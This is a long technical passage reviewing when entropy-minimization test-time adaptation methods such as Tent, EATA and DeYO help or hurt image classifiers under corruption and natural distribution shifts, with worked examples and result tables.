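A good probe score shows only that a linear boundary separates most of the target classes. The account of entropy minimization also requires that there be a low-density gap along that boundary and that the source head can be moved to it without labels.

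Classes can be separable without a gap between them. Suppose a single feature is spread evenly between 0 and 10, with one class below 5 and the other above. A probe would be almost perfect. If the source boundary is at 4, it misclassifies only the points between 4 and 5, so all the errors are near the boundary and 80% of the lower class is classified correctly. But the density is the same at 4 and 5, so with reasonably confident predictions, moving the boundary hardly changes the average entropy, and there is almost no gradient toward 5. The two wide clusters in the worked example were a worse case because the best boundary lay at the peak of the density.

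We can look for a gap by plotting the probe's logits on held-out images and checking for a dip around zero. Training images would be misleading here too, because fitting the probe to them can create a gap even when the classes are identical. In the 2,048-dimensional example with identical classes, the training images' logits form two well-separated groups, one for each label, while the held-out images' logits form a single group centered on zero.

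Even when a gap separates the classes after a shift, entropy minimization may not move the boundary into it. Kirichenko and colleagues made artificial images with a coat or a dress below a 0 or a 1. The network trained on images where the digit and the clothing always agreed used only the digit. In their balanced test set, the digit gives the right answer for about half of each class, so neither class has a correct majority. A new head can separate coats from dresses, but the digits are also easy to separate, and the source boundary probably already lies in the gap between the digits. Lowering entropy would then make the digit-based predictions more confident. Kirichenko and colleagues didn't test entropy minimization, but in Chen, Wei and colleagues' experiments with colored digits, it lowered accuracy when the network relied too heavily on color.

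Rosenfeld and colleagues trained a separate head for each domain and measured the cosine similarity between the heads' weights for the same class, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular directions. This gives a rough idea of how far a source head might have to move. The average similarity was between 0.78 and 0.86 on PACS, but only between 0.20 and 0.44 on VLCS. The best boundaries for different VLCS domains therefore have very different orientations, and moving the source boundary without rotating it may not be enough.

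Low similarity can also come from limited data. In the Gaussian example with centers 4 apart, two heads trained on separate sets of 100 images from the same distribution would have a similarity of only about 0.16, although both point in roughly the right direction. A fair comparison would therefore include pairs of heads trained on different images from the same domain.

Whitening each domain's features removes part of the difference between domains without using target labels. It gives the features zero mean, equal variance in every direction and no correlations, which makes it a more thorough version of normalization recalibration. When Rosenfeld and colleagues whitened the features, the similarity rose to between 0.59 and 0.72 on VLCS and to about 0.90 on PACS. Whitening can therefore bring the required boundary closer to the source head before any entropy step.

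They used the same idea to train a head on the source domains alone, estimating the test domain's whitening from the other domains. On Office-Home, this improved accuracy by about 3 points in each of the four domains compared with an ordinary head on the same features, but on one VLCS domain it lowered accuracy from 66.1% to 62.5%. The gains are much smaller than the 10 to 15 points that the probe showed were available with target labels.

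Entropy minimization on the head alone also seems to leave much of the classes' linear separability unused, since Wang and colleagues' last-layer updates eventually lowered performance. We could measure how much an adaptation method recovers by dividing its gain over the original head by the probe's gain on the same held-out images. If the probe raises accuracy from 50% to 80% and adaptation raises it to 62%, adaptation has recovered 40% of the available improvement. For Tent, this share could exceed 100%, because Tent also changes the features. A second probe after adaptation would show whether the features had become more separable.

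## How corruption severity changes the link between entropy and error

A linear probe uses labels to find a better boundary. Entropy minimization uses only the model's confidence, so it can help only if confidence is related to accuracy. That relation can mean two different things, and corruption may affect them differently.

The between-dataset link is that the model is less accurate on a set of images with higher average entropy than on a set with lower average entropy. The within-dataset link is that, within one set, the model gets the high-entropy images wrong. Methods that choose which images to learn from depend on the within-dataset link, but the between-dataset link is easier to observe.

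### Measuring the link within one dataset

The usual measure of the link between entropy and error within a dataset is the error-detection AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) defines it as the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one. For entropy, it is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong prediction has higher entropy than a randomly chosen correct one, with ties counting as half.

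Suppose a model makes two wrong predictions, with entropies of 0.9 and 0.3, and three correct ones, with entropies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5. The wrong prediction has the higher entropy in five of the six possible pairs of a wrong and a correct prediction, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. An AUROC of 0.5 would mean that entropy is no better than chance at ranking wrong predictions above correct ones.

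Pooling data from several corruptions can make the link between entropy and error within each dataset look much stronger than it is. For example, suppose a model correctly classifies 90 of 100 mildly corrupted photographs but only 10 of 100 severely corrupted ones. Suppose also that every severely corrupted photograph has higher entropy than every mildly corrupted one, but entropy is unrelated to error within each set. The AUROC is then 0.5 within each set but 0.90 for all 200 photographs together, because most errors come from the severe set and most correct predictions come from the mild one.

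Difficulty varies enough across ImageNet-C for this to matter. Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi (2026), in *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?*, ran a ResNet-50 on 1,000 photographs with 15 corruptions at severities 1, 3 and 5. The model's error ranged from 24.7% on slightly brightened images to 93.0% on images with severe impulse noise. At severity 5, one confidence score detected errors better than another for all 15 corruption types. On a separate set of images, however, the first score did worse than the second by at least 0.05 for a particular mix of the same corruptions.

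### The evidence behind Tent

Two observations on CIFAR-100-C led Wang and colleagues to choose entropy for Tent, and they correspond to the two links. The first is that low-entropy predictions are more often correct. This finding covers the whole corrupted benchmark, so differences between corruptions could account for part of it. The second is a strong rank correlation between average entropy and average loss as corruption gets stronger.

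Entropy and loss both fell during adaptation in most of the 75 combinations of corruption and severity, but the rank correlation between the two changes was only 0.22. How much entropy falls is therefore a poor guide to how much the model improves, even on the benchmark that motivated the method.

### Confidence and accuracy drift apart

Calibration is separate from either link. A model is calibrated if its confidence, meaning its highest class probability, matches its accuracy. For example, 80% of its predictions with 80% confidence should be correct. The expected calibration error (ECE) groups predictions with similar confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. If 70 of 100 predictions with 90% confidence are correct, and 60 of another 100 with 60% confidence are correct, the gaps are 0.2 and 0, so the ECE is 0.1.

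*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado et al., 2019) measured calibration on 16 types of corruption at five severities, using a 20-layer residual network for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet. Accuracy and calibration both got worse as severity increased. The table summarizes the expected calibration error (ECE) over all 80 corrupted versions of each test set.

| Dataset | Method | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
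|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary network | 0.057 | 0.127 | 0.288 |
| CIFAR-10 | Temperature scaling | 0.022 | 0.049 | 0.180 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ensemble of ten networks | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.110 |
| ImageNet | Ordinary network | 0.057 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| ImageNet | Temperature scaling | 0.031 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| ImageNet | Ensemble of ten networks | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same constant, chosen on held-out clean images. It works well for mild corruption, but its calibration error rises significantly with severity, probably because a constant that suits clean images is too small for badly corrupted ones. Averaging the predictions of separately trained networks gives better calibration under severe corruption.

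Poor calibration doesn't necessarily weaken the link between entropy and error within a dataset. With two classes, multiplying all the logits by four makes a model far more confident but leaves the order of the entropies unchanged, so the AUROC stays the same. The scaling can still change what entropy minimization does.

In the earlier example, nine correct photographs at +1.5 pulled one error at −0.3 across the boundary. Multiplying these values by four puts the nine at +6 and the error at −1.2. The error still has the highest entropy, so the AUROC is 1 in both cases. But the predictions for the nine are now almost certain, so each has a push of only 0.015, while the error has a push of 0.213 in the wrong direction. The mean push changes from +0.19 to −0.008, and the error moves away from the boundary, stopping at about −1.8.

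This supports Wang and colleagues' suggestion that the entropy loss may interact with calibration and that better uncertainty estimates could improve adaptation. It also means that a good AUROC isn't enough to predict a correction.

### What measurements exist at each severity

Recent figures for the between-dataset link follow the expected pattern. *Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning* (2026) reports how well an ordinary classifier's uncertainty (one minus its confidence) distinguishes corrupted CIFAR-10 images from clean ones. The area under the precision-recall curve rises steadily from 56.4 at severity 1 to 75.0 at severity 5. A useless score would get about 50 if the two sets were the same size. Stronger corruption therefore makes predictions less confident, but their confidence levels still overlap considerably with those on clean images.

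Researchers have measured the within-dataset link at separate severities only sparsely:

- *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024) plots error-detection results against severity for CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C, averaged over 15 corruptions, and concludes that predictions are less trustworthy under covariate shift. The level also depends on how the network was trained. For defocus blur at severity 5, the paper's own training method raised the AUROC by 13.05 points.
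- *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) averages its corruption results over the five severities. None of the methods it tests consistently beats plain softmax confidence across different kinds of failure.
- *RAT* (2025) reports CIFAR-10-C results by corruption type.
- *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) gives an AUROC of 0.815 for softmax confidence on its own corrupted CIFAR-10 images. This figure pools different corruptions, so it may overstate the link within each one.

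Movahhedrad and colleagues analyze the severities separately, but they ask which of four confidence scores is best, not how well entropy works as severity rises. Tent also starts from a recalibrated network, so measurements on unadapted networks may not apply to it.

The within-dataset link must eventually disappear, though. If a corruption erases all information about the class and the classes are equally common, every prediction has the same chance of being right, whatever its entropy, so the AUROC is 0.5. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* shows how abruptly a model can approach this point. The accuracy of Qwen2-VL, a model that answers questions about images, was 99% on clean images and 92% at the second of three levels of darkening, but fell to 22% at the third, where guessing would give 25%. For five other kinds of degradation, its accuracy stayed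 at 87% or above at every level. One step up the severity scale can therefore reduce accuracy by very different amounts for different corruptions.

### Similar rankings, opposite outcomes

The two-cluster example shows why a single AUROC for the whole dataset can fail to predict how adaptation will turn out. With tight clusters (s = 0.5), shifts of 1.5 and 2.5 had the same average starting entropy and nearly the same AUROC, but led to opposite outcomes.

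| Shift | AUROC, both classes | AUROC, lower class only | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.91 | 0.80 | Error falls from 7.9% to 0.003% |
| 2.5 | 0.89 | 0.20 | Error rises from 42% to 50% |

After both shifts, almost all of the upper class is far from the boundary and correctly classified. The overall AUROC stays high because it includes comparisons between these correct predictions and the errors in the lower class. But within the lower class, wrong predictions tend to be uncertain after the smaller shift and confident after the larger one. Entropy minimization then reinforces whichever predictions dominate that class.

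So the within-dataset link is useful only if it also holds within each class cluster, which means the correct-majority condition matters here too. Checking this directly requires labels, and none of the AUROC figures above are broken down by true class.

### Entropy minimization at five severities

Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026), in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, compared the accuracy of Tent and normalization recalibration on all 75 combinations of corruption and severity in CIFAR-10-C. Their source model was a WideResNet-28-10, a 28-layer residual network with ten times the usual number of channels. They started each condition with a fresh copy of the model and used 10,000 images in batches of 200, so Tent took 50 gradient steps per condition.

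On average, Tent raised accuracy by 13.29 points and recalibration alone raised it by 12.17, so the entropy step contributed 1.12 points. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the averages for Tent and recalibration at each severity.

| Severity | No adaptation | Recalibration only | Tent | Added by entropy step | Remaining errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.90% | 90.37% | 90.87% | 0.50 points | 5% |
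| 2 | 81.34% | 88.33% | 89.12% | 0.79 points | 7% |
| 3 | 74.92% | 86.50% | 87.55% | 1.05 points | 8% |
| 4 | 67.64% | 83.38% | 84.79% | 1.41 points | 8% |
| 5 | 56.49% | 79.56% | 81.42% | 1.86 points | 9% |

The entropy step contributes more with each increase in severity, but recalibration's contribution grows faster, from 3.5 points to 23.1. The entropy step therefore accounts for 13% of the total gain at severity 1 but only 7% at severity 5. The entropy step's largest contribution in the study was 3.23 points on severe impulse noise, the hardest condition, where accuracy was 27.08% without adaptation, 63.73% with recalibration and 66.96% with Tent.

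Guha Majumdar and Saha warn against treating the methods' ranking as established, because the confidence intervals for their average gains overlap. Those intervals mostly reflect differences among the 75 conditions. Tent and recalibration processed the same images, so a paired comparison would be more informative. Tent's advantage at all five severities suggests the difference is real, at least for this model.

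Tent lowered accuracy in six of the 75 conditions, all of them mild: brightness at severities 1 to 3, and fog, contrast and defocus blur at severity 1. The unadapted model was already at least 90% accurate on these images. Guha Majumdar and Saha suggest that sharpening already good predictions can help only a little and may overshoot, while recalibration is close to harmless.

Their results only partly support this. On the mildest brightness change, Tent lost 1.14 points, but recalibration alone lost 0.79, so most of the loss came from replacing good source statistics with noisier estimates from 200 images. Recalibration alone also lowered accuracy in one more condition than Tent did (fog at severity 2), so the entropy step sometimes made up for part of the loss.

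### Why the gain can grow as confidence gets worse

These results may seem to conflict with the calibration results. Maharana and colleagues describe the usual worry that a model's self-generated training signals become unreliable under severe shift and move its parameters further from the optimum. The entropy step could still contribute more at severity 5 for several reasons.

The simplest reason Tent corrects more errors at higher severity is that there are more to correct. After recalibration, 9.6% of predictions are wrong at severity 1 and 20.4% at severity 5. The share of those errors that Tent corrects also rises, from 5% to 9%, so this can't be the whole explanation.

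Recalibration probably matters more. Ovadia and colleagues tested networks that hadn't been recalibrated, whereas Tent applies its entropy step to a recalibrated one. At severity 5, that step therefore starts from 79.6% accuracy instead of 56.5%, so a correct majority is plausible for most classes even when the unadapted model does badly.

The model's high confidence on mild corruptions may also limit the gain. Nearly certain predictions produce almost no gradient, while moderate corruption lowers the confidence of correct predictions enough that they can help move errors across the decision boundary. Guha Majumdar and Saha's use of Adam complicates this explanation. Adam divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradient, so small gradients don't necessarily produce small steps. This may also help explain the extra damage on mild corruptions.

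Entropy minimization can work without well-calibrated confidence or individually correct predictions, as long as the predictions' combined effect moves errors toward their true classes. In an extreme case, Press and colleagues removed every correctly classified image and still saw a gain. Noise is a less extreme example. In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, noise inflated confidence more than other corruptions did, to an average of 38 percentage points above accuracy. In Guha Majumdar and Saha's results, the entropy step also contributed most under noise, about 2.0 points. The comparison is loose because the two papers used different corrupted images and only the second recalibrated its model.

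It is less clear how far the pattern extends beyond this one model and dataset. The size of the gain varies. Wang and colleagues' entropy step removed 3.0 points of error on CIFAR-10-C at severity 5, compared with 1.9 here, but they used a smaller network and made their final predictions after adapting to the whole test set. Guha Majumdar and Saha predicted each batch before updating on it. They didn't record the entropy of individual predictions, so their experiment can't show whether the within-dataset link weakened as the gain grew.

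Results on ImageNet-C show the same pattern when the model is adapted to one corruption at a time. Niu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting*, report errors for 15 corruptions at severity 5, which average 66.5% after recalibration and 57.4% after Tent. The entropy step therefore lowers error by about 9 points, compared with about 6 in Wang and colleagues' results over all severities.

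For Gaussian noise, only 15.5% of predictions were correct after recalibration, so most classes can't have had a correct majority at the start. Tent still reached 28.4%. With 1,000 classes, a correct plurality may be enough for Tent to improve accuracy, since errors scattered over many wrong classes could partly cancel out while the correct predictions push in the same direction.

But the gain doesn't always grow with severity. Niu, Wu and colleagues also tested Tent on a stream that mixed all 15 corruptions. It raised accuracy from 39.8% to 41.5% at severity 3, but lowered it from 18.0% to 2.3% at severity 5. Normalization statistics computed from a mixed batch suit none of its corruptions, so the entropy step may not have caused all of the drop.

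Long runs are another risk. When Niu, Wu and colleagues let Tent adapt to one severe corruption after another without resetting it, its accuracy fell toward zero after the first three corruptions (more than 2,300 batches). Guha Majumdar and Saha ran a similar test on CIFAR-10-C at severity 5 and found no collapse. Tent's accuracy on Gaussian noise rose from 74.37% the first time that corruption appeared in the stream to 76.37% the second time. Their stream had only 256 batches and ten classes, so their result doesn't rule out a later collapse.

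### Filtering out high-entropy images

If high-entropy predictions are more often wrong or harmful, leaving them out of the update should improve adaptation. EATA, the method that Niu, Wu and colleagues introduced, does this with a fixed threshold:

H₀ = 0.4 × log C

where C is the number of classes. An image with entropy H below H₀ enters the update with weight exp(H₀ − H), so more confident predictions count more. Images above the threshold get no weight.

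The threshold is 2.76 for ImageNet and 0.92 for CIFAR-10. A prediction split equally between two classes has an entropy of 0.69, so it passes the filter for both datasets even though it lies on the decision boundary. The filter therefore mainly removes images whose predicted probability is spread across many classes, equivalent to an even split among more than about 16 classes for ImageNet or 2.5 for CIFAR-10.

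On ImageNet-C with Gaussian noise, the filter helped more at the higher severity:

| Severity | Tent error | Error with entropy filter | Images kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 45.3% | 43.0% | 76% |
| 5 | 71.6% | 65.7% | 53% |

This suggests that entropy still carries useful information at severity 5. It doesn't show that the link between entropy and error within a dataset is intact, because a high-entropy image can disrupt adaptation without being misclassified. Niu, Wu and colleagues found that thresholds between 0.4 and 0.5 times log C worked well on ImageNet-C. Lower thresholds left too few images to learn from, and higher ones let harmful images through.

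Niu, Chen and colleagues linked collapse to images with large, noisy gradients. SAR, which they describe and extend in *Adapt in the Wild*, uses high entropy to identify and exclude these images, whereas EATA uses it to exclude unreliable predictions. SAR also favors parameter values around which entropy changes little, so that any noisy gradients that get through the filter do less damage. Both filters could fail under a severe shift that makes harmful predictions confident, because they would let those predictions through. A later version of EATA, in *Uncertainty-Calibrated Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting*, adds losses that adjust the model's confidence during adaptation.

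### When the filter stops adaptation

In Guha Majumdar and Saha's experiments, EATA gained an average of 12.25 points, and its accuracy differed from that of recalibration by an average of only 0.09 points across the 75 conditions. They conclude that reliability filtering can restrict adaptation so much that little of the entropy step remains.

The settings Guha Majumdar and Saha used suggest a different cause. EATA has a second filter that removes redundant images. It keeps a running average of the predictions EATA has already learned from, and discards an image if the cosine similarity between its prediction and that average exceeds a threshold. Guha Majumdar and Saha set this threshold to 0.05. Niu, Wu and colleagues used that value for ImageNet, but used 0.4 for CIFAR-10.

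This difference matters because CIFAR-10 has only ten classes. If the classes are balanced, the running average gives each one a probability of about 0.1. The cosine similarity between that average and any prediction is then at least 1/√10, or 0.32, so a threshold of 0.05 discards nearly everything. With 1,000 balanced classes the minimum is 0.03, and confident predictions pass. There is no running average to compare the first batch with, so EATA probably took one useful step in each CIFAR-10 condition and almost none after that.

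The results from the long stream fit this explanation. EATA's accuracy on Gaussian noise was 72.46% at both appearances, the same as with recalibration. Guha Majumdar and Saha also set the weight of the penalty that keeps parameters near their source values to 2,000, the ImageNet setting, instead of 1, the CIFAR-10 setting. The larger weight would have restricted any remaining updates.

Niu, Wu and colleagues found that EATA learned from about 82% of the images with their own CIFAR-10 settings. EATA's average error over all 75 conditions was 19.7%, slightly below Tent's 20.2%. The newer study's finding that EATA and recalibration performed almost equally is therefore weak evidence against filtering by entropy.

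## How the kind of shift changes the link between entropy and error

The corruption benchmarks degrade existing test photographs. Other shifts come from taking new photographs, drawing the objects, collecting unusually difficult images or altering images to mislead the classifier. These shifts affect average confidence very differently, but average confidence is a poor predictor of how well entropy ranks errors within a dataset.

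### Average confidence

The simplest way to estimate a model's accuracy without labels is to use its mean confidence. If a model is 70% confident on average but only 47% accurate, the estimate is wrong by 23 points. Press and colleagues calculated this error for a ResNet-50 on 23 datasets, as a baseline for their own method, which estimates accuracy from how many predictions change during adaptation.

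| Kind of shift | Dataset | Average-confidence error |
|---|---|---|
| Corruptions | ImageNet-C | 10.1 points |
| New photographs | ImageNetV2 | 5.6 |
| New photographs, unusual angles and settings | ObjectNet | 34.6 |
| Sketches | ImageNet-Sketch | 22.3 |
| Paintings, cartoons and other renditions | ImageNet-R | 23.2 |
| Information graphics | Infograph | 54.1 |
| Hard natural photographs | ImageNet-A | 45.1 |
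| Adversarial patches | Patch-IN | 8.1 |
| Obfuscated images | IN-Obfuscations | 99.9 |
| Unfamiliar classes | NINCO | 50.3 |

The error varies widely within the broad categories of shift. ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet both contain new photographs, but the error is six times larger on ObjectNet. Among adversarially altered images, the error ranges from 8 points for patches to 99.9 for obfuscations, which disguise an image's content from automated filters. An error of 99.9 points means the network was nearly certain and almost always wrong.

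The errors for unfamiliar classes and hard photographs should be interpreted differently because they mostly measure the network's confidence. None of ImageNet's 1,000 labels is right for an image in NINCO, so accuracy is zero and the error equals the network's mean confidence. ImageNet-A includes only photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified, so the error there is also close to mean confidence.

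Confidence does fall on these two datasets. On ordinary validation photographs, the network's mean confidence is close to its accuracy of about 76%, since correcting for the gap between them changes most of the errors in the table by only about 3.6 points. On ImageNet-A, mean confidence drops to roughly 45%, but accuracy drops much further. The obfuscated images are worse because confidence rises while accuracy falls to almost zero.

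These figures measure overconfidence across whole datasets and don't show whether entropy can identify the errors within one. Suppose a model classifies 50 images correctly with 90% confidence and another 50 incorrectly with 80% confidence. Its average confidence is 35 points higher than its accuracy, yet confidence separates the errors perfectly. If it made the same predictions with 50% confidence each, its average confidence would equal its accuracy, but confidence couldn't distinguish errors from correct predictions.

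### Ranking errors within a dataset

In *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, Shin and Kim (2026) measured the within-dataset link for several networks, using confidence instead of entropy. The table gives the error-detection AUROC for three of them, including two vision transformers, ViT-B/16 and Swin-B. The ImageNet-C column averages 75 separate scores, one for each combination of corruption and severity, so pooling doesn't inflate it.

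| Network | Ordinary photographs | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.876 | 0.843 | 0.824 | 0.554 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.878 | 0.856 | 0.827 | 0.684 |
| Swin-B | 0.861 | 0.832 | 0.820 | 0.669 |

Entropy ranks wrong predictions above correct ones almost as well on renditions as on corruptions, even though Press and colleagues' average-confidence error was more than twice as large for renditions. The two papers probably used differently trained ResNet-50s, so the comparison is loose. Still, it suggests that a model can be badly overconfident on renditions overall and yet be less confident about the ones it gets wrong.

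On ImageNet-A, confidence is barely better than chance at separating the ResNet-50's correct predictions from its errors. This is probably partly because the dataset's construction selects against this architecture. Larger transformers do better, with AUROC rising from 0.656 for ViT-S/16 to 0.724 for ViT-L/16, so the strength of the link depends on the model as well as the images.

Entropy may not behave exactly like confidence. Shin and Kim also tested GEN, a score based on a generalized form of entropy. It ranked errors about as well as confidence on ImageNet-R, but its AUROC for ViT-B/16 on noisy images was 0.80, compared with 0.86 for confidence.

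Another of their baselines, fDBD, is relevant to the boundary condition because it scores an image by how far its features are from the decision boundaries. On ImageNet-R it separated errors from correct predictions better than confidence did for all three networks, with an AUROC between 0.84 and 0.86. Errors on renditions therefore tend to lie closer to the boundaries than correct predictions do. This supports the condition, but only indirectly, because the score also depends on how far the features are from the training average. The comparison also pools images from all classes, so it can't show whether each class has a correct majority.

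### When low entropy depends on the wrong feature

A low-entropy prediction can be wrong when the model relies on a feature that no longer indicates the class. *Entropy is not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation* separates reliable features, such as an object's shape, from those that indicate the class only in the source data, such as its background. Either kind can produce a large logit, and entropy depends only on the total logit for each class, regardless of which features contributed to it.

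For example, suppose a positive logit means "waterbird", and the logit is the sum of a contribution from the bird's shape and one from the background. Two waterbirds are photographed on land:

| | Shape | Background | Logit | Prediction | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird A | +3 | −1 | +2 | Waterbird, 88% | 0.37 |
| Bird B | +1 | −3 | −2 | Landbird, 88% | 0.37 |

The two predictions have the same entropy, but only the one for bird A is right. Removing the shape distinguishes them. Bird A's logit falls to −1, so the probability of its original prediction drops from 88% to 27%. Bird B's logit falls to −3, so the probability of "landbird" rises to 95%.

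DeYO, the paper's adaptation method, does this with real images:

1. It cuts the image into a 4 × 4 grid and shuffles the pieces, which destroys the object's shape but preserves local detail.
2. It runs the network on the original and shuffled images and measures how far the probability of the originally predicted class falls.
3. It learns only from images with low entropy and a large fall, and gives more weight to those with lower entropy or a larger fall.

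The paper tested this on Waterbirds and on handwritten digits with misleading colors, and measured both average accuracy and accuracy on the worst-classified group.

| Method | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | Digits, average | Digits, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 83.2% | 64.9% | 63.4% | 20.1% |
| Tent | 83.0% | 54.1% | 57.1% | 9.8% |
| EATA | 82.4% | 52.4% | 60.8% | 18.0% |
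| DeYO | 87.4% | 73.9% | 78.2% | 67.4% |

Tent barely changes average accuracy on Waterbirds but lowers worst-group accuracy by almost 11 points. EATA does slightly worse. In the worst group, the quarter of images with the lowest entropy had the lowest accuracy, so EATA's entropy filter keeps the predictions most likely to be wrong.

The Waterbirds result also shows the limits of counting correct predictions. Before adaptation, the model classified a majority of the worst group correctly, almost 65%. But many of its errors on that group were confident, and other birds on the same background probably pushed the group's predictions the wrong way too. The digits are a clearer case, since only a fifth of the worst group started out correct.

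Entropy is more useful on ImageNet-C. The paper divided 50,000 photographs with Gaussian noise at severity 5 by entropy and by the effect of shuffling, and measured accuracy before adaptation:

| | Small effect of shuffling | Large effect of shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| High entropy | 9.9% (42,095 images) | 33.7% (1,513 images) |
| Low entropy | 33.5% (1,426 images) | 49.1% (4,966 images) |

Overall, accuracy was about 46% for low-entropy images and 11% for high-entropy ones, so lower entropy still goes with higher accuracy within the dataset, even under this severe corruption. The shuffling test adds information at both levels of entropy, but the benefit for adaptation is small. Across the 15 corruptions at severity 5, DeYO averaged 48.6%, compared with 47.8% for EATA and 43.1% for Tent.

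Shuffling works as a test only if shape is a reliable feature. If the target classes differed mainly in texture, a correct prediction might stay the same after shuffling, and DeYO would discard it.

### Newer models are often less overconfident

Some current models are much better calibrated under these shifts than the ResNet-50. *M-PFT* (2026), which tunes the text prompts of vision-language models, reports an average calibration error before tuning of only 3.92% across ImageNetV2, ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R, measured on the classes later used for tuning. On the same four datasets, the ResNet-50's average-confidence errors from Press and colleagues have a mean of 24 points. Its calibration error must be at least that large, because overconfident and underconfident predictions cancel out in the average-confidence error but not in the calibration error.

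*Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) finds that some newer image classifiers are underconfident rather than overconfident. ConvNeXt, a recent convolutional network, remains underconfident on ImageNet-C, ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-A, while older models become less well calibrated under shift. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) reports calibration errors above 55% on ImageNet-Sketch for uncorrected models.

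Underconfidence could help entropy minimization by strengthening the gradients from correct predictions, but it doesn't guarantee stability. In the ZeroSiam paper, Chen and colleagues describe ConvNeXt-Tiny, a small version of ConvNeXt, as prone to collapse. They attribute this to its lower initial accuracy, which makes the entropy gradients less reliable.

### Small gains on natural shifts

In *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared entropy-based methods on corruptions and on the same four natural shifts: ImageNetV2, ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R. They used CLIP with a ViT-B/16 image encoder, which has no batch statistics to recalibrate, so the gains come from the gradient steps.

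| Method | Natural shifts | Corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 57.2% | 25.5% |
| Tent | 57.6% | 26.9% |
| SAR | 57.5% | 31.6% |
| DeYO | 57.9% | 35.0% |

DeYO corrects about 13% of the errors on corrupted images but less than 2% of those on natural shifts. CLIP starts out more than twice as accurate on the natural shifts, so a shortage of correct predictions probably doesn't explain the difference. Huang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.93 between the entropy of a batch and its accuracy, but a strong link between entropy and accuracy across datasets doesn't guarantee a gain.

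One proposed explanation is that corruptions change low-level image statistics, which normalization layers are well suited to correct. Sketches and unusual photographs differ in more abstract ways. If so, Tent may be limited by what its parameters can change, even where the class clusters are intact. The results can't show whether this limit or overlapping clusters is the cause.

Results from TPS fit this explanation. CLIP's text embeddings, one per class, act as its head, and TPS learns a separate correction for each. It reached 63.0% on the natural shifts but only 27.4% on corruptions. Moving the boundaries class by class may therefore suit natural shifts better than moving all the features through shared parameters. However, TPS also uses many altered copies of each image. ZERO, which uses such copies without a gradient step, reached 60.9%, so the copies probably account for much of the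 gain.

Averages over several natural shifts can also hide opposite effects. BATCLIP, which adapts CLIP's normalization layers with a different objective, gained 2.0 points on ImageNet-R but lost 1.8 on ImageNet-Sketch.

### Which condition is likely to fail

Low accuracy can show that most classes lack a correct majority, but not whether their clusters are intact. The evidence is therefore stronger for failures of the correct-majority condition than for failures of the intact-cluster condition.

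| Kind of shift | Condition more likely to fail | Measured or inferred |
|---|---|---|
| New photographs (ImageNetV2) | Neither, for most classes | Inferred from the small average-confidence error |
| Sketches and renditions | Correct majority, in some classes | Inferred, though new heads recover much of the lost accuracy under similar style changes |
| Misleading color or background | Correct majority, in the worst group | Measured for digits; on Waterbirds a majority existed but didn't prevent harm |
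| Hard natural photographs (ImageNet-A) | Correct majority | True of the original ResNet-50 by selection; inferred for newer models |
| Obfuscated images | Correct majority | Measured through near-zero accuracy |
| Unfamiliar classes | Correct majority | True by definition, since no available label is right |

Whether a model classifies most images in a class correctly also depends on the model. CLIP classifies 48% of ImageNet-A correctly without adaptation, so it may be right on most images in many classes, even though the photographs were selected because a ResNet-50 misclassified them. On ImageNetV2, both conditions may hold for most classes, yet Wang and colleagues found that Tent brought no improvement. The remaining errors may come from images that are ambiguous between two classes, which would leave no gap between the classes for the decision boundary to move into.

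Information graphics may not cluster by class. They often combine text with several objects, so images of the same class may have little in common in feature space. Unfamiliar classes could instead form tight clusters of their own, which entropy minimization would then push toward a wrong label. Both are inferences, since Press and colleagues measured feature cluster quality only on three collections of corrupted images.

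## What happens to feature clusters during adaptation

Press and colleagues examined the features directly because accuracy before and after adaptation can't show whether the features behave as the cluster account predicts. They ran Tent on corrupted photographs for up to 50,000 steps and recorded how tightly the features clustered and how far the clusters moved from the features of clean photographs.

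### Measuring tightness and drift

To measure tightness, they divided the features into clusters with k-means, a standard algorithm that assigns each point to the nearest of k centers, and computed the silhouette score. For a single point, this is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the point's average distance to the other members of its own cluster and b is its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. The score for a dataset is the average over all points. It approaches 1 when clusters are compact and far apart, and 0 when they run into each other.

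To measure drift, they computed the mean feature vector of each class on ImageNet's clean validation photographs. They then paired each class mean with one k-means center so that the average distance between partners was as small as possible. They call this average the Shift distance.

A small example shows how the two measures differ. Four photographs, each with one feature, form two clusters, and the clean class means are 0.5 and 5.5.

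| Features | Silhouette score | Shift distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 and 5, 6 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 0.4, 0.6 and 5.4, 5.6 | 0.96 | 0 |
| 2.4, 2.6 and 7.4, 7.6 | 0.96 | 2 |
| 1.2, 1.8 and 16.2, 16.8 | 0.96 | 6 |

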